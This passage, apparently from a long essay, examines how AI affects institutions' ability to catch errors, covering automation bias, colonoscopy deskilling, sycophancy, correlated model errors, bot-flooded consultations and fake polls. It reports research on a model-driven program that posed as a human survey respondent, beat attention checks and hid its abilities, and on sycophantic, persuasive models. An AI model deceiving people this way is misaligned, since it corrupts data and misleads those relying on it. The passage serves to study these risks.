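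Paying people for accuracy helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues offered 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". When they reminded people of this before every question, the share who declined to answer rose from 2 to 8 per cent with AI and from 32 to 41 per cent without it. Participants also asked the AI less often and got more answers right. Incentives had a larger effect on the logic puzzles, raising the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 per cent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*.

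The film questions are an extreme case. Participants had little to check the advice against, and the newer models the researchers tried answered many of the same questions correctly. Most people have learned that AI is usually more accurate than they are about obscure facts, and the participants applied that rule in a case where it failed.

Professionals doing their own jobs may also be more careful than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks they had no stake in. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker automation bias or none, though the radiologists are an important exception.

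People can also make too little use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result suggests that doctors don't automatically defer to a machine.

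### Explanations and forced pauses

Experiments do not show that AI explanations reliably reduce automation bias, as Kasneci and Kasneci note, even though explanations give a checker something to examine. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One reason may be that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Citations can have the same effect. Kasneci and Kasneci use "legitimacy laundering" for cases where a system's citations make a conclusion look well supported although the cited passages do not justify it.

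Designers have also tried making people stop and think before they accept an answer, a step researchers call a cognitive forcing function. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, these steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the versions that worked best.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether two exercises reduced overreliance on AI among 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to imagine changing a key step, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. According to the abstract, the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this is true only in comparison with the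 other exercise. None of the three exercise groups differed significantly in overreliance from the group that did no exercise. After one statistical adjustment, people who did the assumptions exercise appeared to judge the drafts less accurately than people who did no exercise.

*Who Does What?* (2026) cites other studies which found that forced reflection can make automation bias worse, and also mentions doctors who grow tired of constant alerts. Kasneci and Kasneci still recommend steps that force reflection before high-impact decisions, which goes beyond what these results support. A reviewer who pauses has more time but still lacks an independent answer to compare with the machine's.

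### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who stops practising may eventually lose the ability to catch errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI that pointed out possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

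Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the UK's Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, which may have left doctors tired or rushed (reproduced in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might just have changed their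 habits. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

The patients also differed, but one difference should have slightly raised detection instead of lowering it. The later group included more men, and doctors find more adenomas in men. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The study gives no sign that doctors started missing more cancers, but it was far too small to tell.

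A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors used AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

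| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, and this was the only significant change. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' final results were almost the same as their first. The trial was large enough to provide evidence against a loss as big as the Polish study's central estimate, but not against a smaller one.

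Both studies may be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, and may have got used to waiting for the machine to point something out. If so, they lost attention more than skill, and might have regained that attention after a few months without AI. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, which makes their individual results unreliable.

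Patients may still be better off when the AI is on. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they did not, though her own hospital tried a similar system and found no benefit. For error correction, it matters whether doctors who use AI every day still catch the growths it misses, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured this.

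### Flattery and persuasion

Suppose a minister asks an AI assistant whether her new benefit rule is working, and mentions that she designed it. If the assistant is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its users, it could remove a doubt that would have led her to investigate.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Flattering answers made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their models flattering.

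The experiments show that flattery can make people less willing to reconsider, and that they may not recognise it as a fault in the adviser. But a quarrel with a friend differs from a failing policy, because a minister has officials and opponents who will contradict her, and a policy's failure can show up in statistics.

AI can also change people's minds, and whether this helps correct errors depends on whether its claims are true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured both persuasion and accuracy in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. The models persuaded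 mainly by supplying a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A government or company that tuned a model only to persuade could therefore spread errors unintentionally.

AI's ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. Since AI can evidently persuade people of both true and false claims, it matters who instructs the model and whether anyone checks what it tells people.

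Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies. Newer ones may flatter less or make fewer false claims, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. How people respond to flattery and to a stream of confidently stated facts will probably change more slowly than the models do.

### Second opinions from another model

Someone who doubts an AI system's answer can easily ask a second system. The earlier calculation with three auditors showed that this helps little if the checkers make the same mistakes, and researchers have now measured how often AI models make the same mistakes.

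One method is to take the questions that two models both get wrong and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. If a question has three wrong options and the models choose among them at random, they will match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs among 71 models matched 60 per cent of the time on such questions. In a larger set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

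Random choice is too low a baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are tempting to anybody. Two students who had never met would also match more than a third of the time when both were wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore uses the other models' mistakes to estimate how attractive each wrong answer is, and measures how much more often a pair agrees than this would predict.

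For a reviewer who only wants to know whether a claim is true, it doesn't matter whether two models make the same mistake for the same reason. What matters is how often both accept a false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give this rate as:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent, the share that both accept is 0.5 per cent when their errors are unrelated and about 2.5 per cent when the correlation is 0.3, which is typical of the models tested. At that correlation, the weaker model exposes only half of the stronger one's errors, compared with 90 per cent if the errors were unrelated.

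Larger panels of models do not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as its best member. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven.

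Human annotators did better on the same measure, with a value between 4 and 6, but Kohli defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. That definition favours people and would count a mistake as correct if most people shared it.

Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models that Kim and colleagues studied were older still. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models available in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3 per cent, so measuring pairs understates how often all the models fail together. Seventeen is a small number of problems, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few of them. Companies have since replaced the leading models in this test too, and better models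 will have solved some of the 17.

Choosing models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download and found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. With the same method of reading the models' judgements, both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. Tieman and Markou had more success by choosing groups of five models whose answers to unrelated questions differed most in structure. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

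Shared errors can also affect people when several organisations judge them separately. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to an AI model. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom the models had misjudged would have found it hard to get a different opinion, and no employer would have discovered the error by interviewing her.

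Some errors that AI models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because the test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The more consistent the models are, the fewer of their shared errors the test can detect.

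### When a better adviser hides its remaining errors

This doesn't mean that people should refuse to rely on a source that is more accurate than they are, but errors can become harder to correct even as they become rarer. Suppose a benefits agency makes 1,000 decisions a month. Its clerks get 100 wrong, and a reviewer who works out each case herself catches 70 per cent of the errors. The agency then switches to an AI system that gets only 20 wrong. The reviewer now sees the system's answer first, nearly always agrees, and catches 10 per cent of its errors.

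| Arrangement | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks with an independent reviewer | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| AI with a reviewer who usually agrees | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| The same AI after a new rule confuses it | 100 | 10 | 90 |

In an ordinary month the switch is a clear improvement, because 18 claimants suffer from an uncorrected error instead of 30. But the agency also learns what is going wrong from the errors the reviewer catches. A supervisor who sees 70 cases a month could notice that clerks keep misreading the same rule, while two cases are too few to show a pattern.

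The switch stops being worthwhile if the AI makes more than about 33 errors a month, because at that point the reviewer would miss 30 of them, as many as before the switch. The agency would have trouble noticing, since the number of errors caught would rise only from two to three. Even after the new rule, when the reviewer misses 90 errors, the ten caught look like a great improvement on the 70 caught before the switch.

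The agency can keep most of the benefit by having the reviewer decide a random 200 of the 1,000 cases before she sees the AI's answer. If she still catches 70 per cent of the errors in those cases, she will find about 3 in an ordinary month and about 14 after the new rule. That increase would be a clear warning, and she would do only a fifth of the original work. She may catch fewer if the AI's remaining errors are in unusually difficult cases. She would also have to work without a second AI model, since it might make the same mistakes as the first.

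## Polls, public consultations and complaints in the field

In October 2023 the UK government asked the public whether to restrict disposable vapes, as part of a wider consultation on smoking. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks, and officials concluded that 90,835 came from bots, programs that submit forms automatically. The public-health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published an analysis of the episode in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), their analysis is the first peer-reviewed evidence of automated interference on this scale in a formal public health consultation.

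Contamination is the share of responses in a channel that do not come from the people they claim to represent. Its effect on a count depends on how the fake responses differ from the real ones:

observed support = (1 − c)p + cq

Here c is the share of responses that are fake, p is support among real respondents and q is support among fake ones. In the vaping consultation, c was 0.765. Among the real respondents who answered the question, 79.6 per cent wanted restrictions on disposable vapes, so p was 0.796. Nearly all the fake responses opposed restrictions, so q was close to 0. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be 0.235 × 0.796, or about 19 per cent.

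Whoever sent the bots used far more than they needed. About 16,500 fake responses, or 37 per cent contamination, would have reduced support to half and been less conspicuous.

In principle, officials could correct a contaminated count without finding the fakes, by estimating the share of fakes and the level of support among them, then working backwards to real support. This is unreliable when contamination is high. An observed figure of 18.7 per cent implies real support of 62 per cent if 70 per cent of the count is fake, and 94 per cent if 80 per cent is fake. Officials therefore had to identify the individual fakes.

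### How officials caught the bots

The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains how officials identified fake responses. The fake responses contained data that did not fit how a person moves through the online form. Many were duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. Officials removed them, and the government went ahead with a ban.

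According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), Maani and Gilmore used a freedom of information request to learn more about the flagged responses. None contained any written text. All but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9 per cent of those opposed the restrictions. But the health department, citing freedom of information exemptions, refused to release the technical data behind how it classified the responses, so nobody outside government could verify the classification.

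The responses are so uniform that they were very likely automated, but it is less certain that no real people were behind them. A campaign website could collect its supporters' clicks and forward them from one server, which would also produce rapid duplicates from a few addresses. Organised campaigns have dominated such consultations before, supplying 665,989 of the 668,433 responses when the UK consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes. If a tenth of the flagged vaping responses had come from real opponents, support would have been about 60 per cent instead of 79.6. Support would have lost its majority only if about 18 per cent or more had. That seems unlikely, but outsiders have to rely on the department's account.

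The case also doesn't show that anyone used generative AI. *The Guardian* wrote of "AI bots", but Maani and Gilmore did not establish what technology produced the responses, and a simple script can tick three boxes. AI matters more for future consultations, because it could write varied comments and submit them at a human pace, which would remove most of the clues that officials relied on. Maani told *The Guardian* that "what we can't catch, we don't know about", so the health department's success in this case is weak evidence of how often officials detect automated responses.

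Even an uncontaminated consultation measures public opinion poorly, because people choose whether to respond. Consultations are more useful for gathering reasons and evidence, and the vaping bots supplied neither. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the US law on federal rule-making does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Bots still waste the time of officials who weigh arguments and ignore totals, but are less likely to mislead them. However, the UK government published percentages for and against most of its proposals, and ministers and reporters can quote them as if they came from a poll.

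### Real people with AI-written opinions

AI wrote some of the responses to a European Union consultation on tobacco rules in 2026. The tobacco company Philip Morris put posters with QR codes in tobacco shops. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, customers who scanned the codes answered multiple-choice questions, and a tool then offered to write a first-person statement that they could send to the European Commission. In the Netherlands, people did this more than 700 times. The broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer ran about 65,000 responses from 15 countries through AI-detection software, which classed about 30 per cent as AI-written.

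Using that 30 per cent as c in the formula would be a mistake, because software that recognises AI-written text cannot determine whether the sender exists or agrees with the text. A customer who scans the company's code, answers questions and sends the result is a real person who may well hold that opinion, although DutchNews calls these responses fake. Other people probably used a chatbot on their own initiative, some of them to support the rules.

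The more serious criticism is that the tool helped only one side. Eunews (2026) reports that it offered dozens of talking points, most of them against stricter rules, and that a group of Dutch lung specialists complained that it gave supporters of the rules nothing. Such a tool can change the balance of responses even when every respondent is real, because it makes responding easier for people with one opinion. Philip Morris denied steering the answers. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) quotes the company as saying it is "committed to facilitating participation".

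Officials can also be too quick to suspect fakes. In another EU consultation, on tobacco taxes, a Commission official thought that a late surge of opposition was probably coordinated. According to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback*, the Commission also believed that some submissions falsely carried the names of public health experts. A writer in The Critic, a British magazine, replied that 18,480 responses were not many for taxes that would affect tens of millions of people, and that 4.6 million people had responded to an EU consultation on daylight saving time. This is a fair point about the total, but it does not explain the suspected false names. A government that dislikes the responses could dismiss them as coming from bots, much as a politician can dismiss a true recording as a deepfake. That would be harder if the government published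 how it classifies responses or let an independent auditor see the technical data.

### American comment counts

The form that collects comments can also make the count wrong. US federal agencies publish proposed rules on regulations.gov and invite comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, where the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

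The flaw misled the public about at least one important proposal. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change the rules for federal grants, but the site has published only 164,654. Marcum and Haddad publicised the problem in July 2026. On 4 September the General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form, although the researchers don't know whether their work prompted the change.

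This is a good example of error correction, because the flaw was repaired soon after it was publicized. Outsiders could detect it because the site shows both how many comments an agency has received and how many it has published. Marcum and Haddad checked a random sample of 300 proposals and found that the two numbers were close for most of them. But for one maintenance order, covering a single model of aircraft, the site showed 656,575 comments received and four published. A gap can have an innocent cause, since the Environmental Protection Agency publishes one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. The old totals, including the million that the researchers created, are still on the site and could mislead someone who looks them up in ten years.

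SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes apparently fake public comments that oppose renewable energy and promote fossil fuels, some of them submitted under real people's names. Advocates in Ohio fear that agencies will keep receiving comments in the names of people who never authorised them or do not exist, and regulators have done little about it.

When commenters give contact details, officials can estimate the share of fake comments without any software by phoning a random sample. If they reach all 200 people in a sample and 60 deny having sent anything, the estimate is about 30 per cent, give or take 6 points. Some people will not answer, and officials would have to report them separately, since an unanswered call could mean either a false name or a busy commenter.

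### Survey respondents that don't exist

A pollster can choose whom to question, which should make a poll harder to flood than a consultation. But many online polls are "opt-in", meaning they recruit volunteers, often for small rewards. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, built a program to test whether AI could pass as one of these volunteers. The program, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), used OpenAI's o4-mini, a model now several generations old. For each trial, Westwood gave it a new invented identity, with an age, education, income and home state. It kept track of its earlier answers to stay consistent, imitated human reading speeds and mouse movements, and made typing errors.

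Westwood evaluated 43,800 answers in all. In one part of the study, he gave the program 20 attention checks, questions that pollsters use to catch bots and careless people, and repeated each 300 times. It failed only 10 of these 6,000 trials. It also hid its abilities, declining 97.7 per cent of the time when he set it tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as writing code in FORTRAN. One weakness was that it named 74.8 per cent of American state capitals correctly, which is suspiciously high for a person.

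When Westwood added a single instruction telling the program to favour Republicans, the share of its answers backing the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38.3 to 97.3 per cent. The party affiliations it reported hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only the balance of parties in the sample would not have noticed. He then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 election, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led.

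Those numbers are small mainly because the election was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of two percentage points is 32 people, so adding 33 fake responses for the other candidate reverses it, whether a person or a machine invents them. If 80 per cent of the same sample supported a policy, it would take more than 960 fake responses against it to turn that majority into a minority.

Bogus responses more easily spoil a poll that measures an uncommon harm. Suppose 2 per cent of benefit claimants are behind on their rent. If 5 per cent of a poll's respondents are bogus and half of these say they are behind, the poll will show 4.4 per cent. If a mistaken benefit rule then raises the true figure to 3 per cent, the poll will show about 5.4 per cent. It would show the same if the true figure had stayed at 2 per cent and the bogus share had risen from 5 to 7 per cent. A pollster could not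 tell from the result whether the policy was failing or the sample had got worse. This problem is more relevant to detecting hidden failures than a reversed lead in an election poll is.

### The dispute over how common AI respondents are

Westwood showed that his program could complete a survey once he gave it access. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that infiltrating a survey company is much harder. Companies with a panel of regular respondents track the respondents' devices and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys, so a fake respondent would have to build up a believable history. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, which prevents others from checking his results.

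The first objection is strong, and Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and get them selected for polls. He thinks polls that recruit people through random addresses or phone numbers are probably immune. The second objection is weaker, because publishing the code could help fraudsters, though he could have let independent researchers test it privately. Rothschild and colleagues have an interest in the dispute, because one of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and Rothschild used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

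Field measurements so far suggest that AI produces few of the responses to online surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues, recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from most of the sources appeared to come from a machine. The exception was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about 16 per cent of 400 responses did. Gordon concluded that these probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because the answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas AI chatbots that the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people.

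Prolific funded this study and created the detection tool, which outsiders cannot test, as Westwood points out. In trials the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five AI systems, used 25 times each, and the tool might miss a system designed to evade it. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, so a survey with looser standards might attract more bots. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, which used different detection tests, also found large differences between the seven platforms it covered.

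Careless or dishonest people currently seem to be a larger problem for online surveys than bots. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* expects 5 to 10 per cent of responses to be junk, depending on the platform. This balance may change, since using AI to earn survey rewards is getting easier. Gordon said he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

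### Screening out bogus respondents

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from an opt-in poll of 11,114 people (Mercer 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*).

The first method was to ask four trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly no. For example, 10 per cent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 per cent said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. The second was an automated service that gives people a short test before the survey and checks their devices and locations. The third was to ask for a name and home address and look for a match in a national file of registered voters.

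Pew did not know which respondents were bogus, so it used indirect signs of quality. One was how many people answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things. Another was how many gave irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently AI-written answers when asked to write about their own situation.

| Method | Respondents removed | Said yes to 10 or more questions | Poor written answers |
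|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Automated service | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Match with voter file | 64% | 12% | About 12% |

The identity check removed the most people and made the sample slightly worse. About half of the respondents declined to give their name and address, and they were mostly genuine. Only 3 per cent of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed to give their details. Someone who lies to collect rewards may be willing to give a name and address, perhaps another person's, while an honest respondent worries about privacy. The check also removed people who had never registered to vote.

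Trap questions did much better and kept most of the sample. But they work because bogus respondents say yes too often, whereas Westwood's program never claimed to have visited the Moon or to live in an invented town. In its November 2024 survey, Pew classed only 1 per cent of written answers as probably AI-generated, though Mercer warns that less obvious ones may have been missed. The results are therefore a good guide to removing careless people, but not to removing capable AI systems.

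Removing bogus respondents can make an estimate less accurate. All three screening methods increased the poll's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 presidential election. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, which partly offset the sample's lean towards Democrats. A pollster who judged the methods by this result alone would have wrongly concluded that bogus respondents improved the data.

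### Polls that nobody conducted

Inventing a whole poll is simpler than deceiving a real pollster. The company Wedgewood Polls published a survey of a Senate primary in Louisiana in June 2026, and then many polls on the autumn elections. *The New York Times* and other publishers of polling averages picked up its numbers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) recounts how FiftyPlusOne, one of these publishers, caught the company. Wedgewood shared raw data with FiftyPlusOne on 15 October, and FiftyPlusOne investigated and asked for comment. On 20 October Wedgewood admitted that it had no real data behind most of its polls. It was not the only one, since AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' professional association, called it "another organization" that had produced fake polls.

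AI systems had meanwhile repeated the numbers. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, was monitoring how seven AI and search services answered voters' questions about 63 elections. It found Wedgewood's polls in 869 of 151,872 answers (about 0.6 per cent), covering 15 of the elections. Of the answers containing these polls, none that it reviewed about the elections in Georgia cast doubt on the pollster. The services cited websites that collect polls, never Wedgewood's own site. A voter who checked a chatbot's answer against one of those websites would have found the same invented number and might have taken it for confirmation.

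The fraud lasted about four months and ended because someone examined the raw data. An election would also have tested the polls, since the vote count shows when polls are badly wrong. A poll on patient satisfaction with rural hospitals has no comparable test, so a fabricated one could go undetected for much longer. Publishers could ask new pollsters for raw data before using their work, although AI could make convincing raw data easier to invent.

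### When more people complain

AI can also bring in more reports from real people. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that complaints about banks and lenders to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had increased fivefold by September 2026. Chen credits the finding to research by Chris Schmitz, who studies AI governance, and says the increase came from ordinary people who could finally manage the paperwork.

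The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Chen does not give the starting date for the fivefold rise or explain how Schmitz separated the effect of AI from other causes. Banks might have treated customers worse, or companies that file complaints for clients might have expanded. Researchers could test the explanation better by comparing the growth in complaints among people who do and do not use AI, or by asking a random sample of complainants how they wrote theirs.

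If the explanation is right, the rise mostly makes failures easier to detect. In Ana's case, only one household in twenty phoned the benefits agency. If AI wrote the letter for anyone who described the problem, perhaps one in four would complain, and the agency would receive 10,000 reports instead of 2,000. The extra complaints would probably come from the people who find official forms hardest, and a benefits agency particularly needs to hear from them.

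A large increase in genuine complaints need not make a common problem harder to detect, whereas fake complaints use up investigators' limited attention. Suppose an office usually receives 2,000 complaints a month, 40 per cent of them about one faulty rule. Staff who read a random 200 will find about 80 that mention it. If the total rises to 10,000 genuine complaints with the same mix, a random 200 will still contain about 80, so the office can detect the faulty rule as easily as before without hiring anyone.

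Individuals are harder to help. If an agency receives 10,000 complaints a month and staff can resolve only 2,000, the backlog reaches 96,000 after a year, which is four years' work. People who need a quick answer would be worse off even as the agency learned more about what was going wrong. AI-written complaints can also take longer to check because they can contain errors or invented details. Chen describes similar pressure on courts from people who represent themselves, and on parliamentary inquiries in Australia.

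A sudden change in how easily people can complain makes totals hard to compare over time. Complaints might rise fivefold because there is five times as much harm, or because five times as many people report the same harm. Each company's share of complaints is more informative than the total. If complaints about every bank rise fivefold, easier filing is the likely cause, but a bank whose complaints rise twentyfold while the others' rise fivefold deserves an investigation.

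### Identity checks and who they keep out

Identity checks could stop many fake responses, but they also deter real people from responding. Azzurra Moores of Demos, a British think tank, made this point to *The Guardian* about the vaping consultation.

Verasight's *solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists the company's requirements for members of its survey panel: a mobile number with a major American carrier, details that match public records such as voter registration or car ownership, and a record of taking surveys consistently from the place where they registered. These requirements would make large-scale fraud expensive, though Verasight has a commercial reason to emphasise that. But someone who has no car, has never registered to vote and moves often would find it hard to join, and may be more likely than most to depend on public services.

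How much it matters that an identity check deters real people depends on what the channel is for. A count of opinion suffers little if the people who stay away hold the same views as those who respond. If a check on the vaping consultation had stopped 99 per cent of the bots and half of the real people, about 900 fake and 14,000 real responses would have remained, and the fake share would have fallen from 76 per cent to 6 per cent. Assuming the lost respondents held the same views as the rest, observed support would have been about 75 per cent, close to the true figure of 79.6 per cent.

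Unlike a poll response, a single complaint may be the only report of a failure. A care worker who has seen patients mistreated may be afraid to give her name, and so may a migrant who thinks the agency will pass it on. An identity check would block these reports. Nobody would know how many had been lost, and statistical adjustment could not recover the facts in them.

Officials therefore have good reason to treat counts and leads separately. They could include only verified people in published percentages, but still accept anonymous reports and investigate any that contain something they can check. Bots could still waste investigators' time with false reports, but they could not use those reports to create a false majority.

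Checks that officials run after people respond require no extra effort from honest respondents. The health department's search for duplicates and suspicious internet addresses was one such check, and it worked against clumsy bots. Maani and Gilmore also suggest limiting the number of responses from one internet address and using puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. These measures would make a simple attack harder, but AI can solve many such puzzles, and people sharing a library's internet connection could reach the limit.

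Surveying only invited people avoids much of the problem, because bots cannot volunteer. The benefits agency already has a list of everyone it pays, so it could phone 200 people chosen at random from those whose top-ups fell in April and ask whether the new amount reflected their normal pay. Ana would not have to fill in a form, prove who she was, or know that anything had gone wrong.

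## News, censorship and public criticism under AI

If the benefits agency phones its own claimants, it may discover that the new rule has failed and tell nobody. Newspapers, bloggers and protesters make failures harder to hide, because they inform voters as well as officials. AI could reduce the number of people who are able or willing to criticise a policy, or the number who hear the criticism. Either change might lead officials to correct fewer mistakes. Researchers have measured some of AI's effects on criticism and on attention to it, but hardly any have measured AI's effect on whether officials correct mistakes. The best evidence linking criticism and public attention to correction is still the earlier research on Indian and American newspapers.

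### Visits to news sites

Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links in many of its search results. A reader who finds the answer there may never visit the website it came from. If she doesn't, the website can't earn money by showing her advertisements or selling her a subscription.

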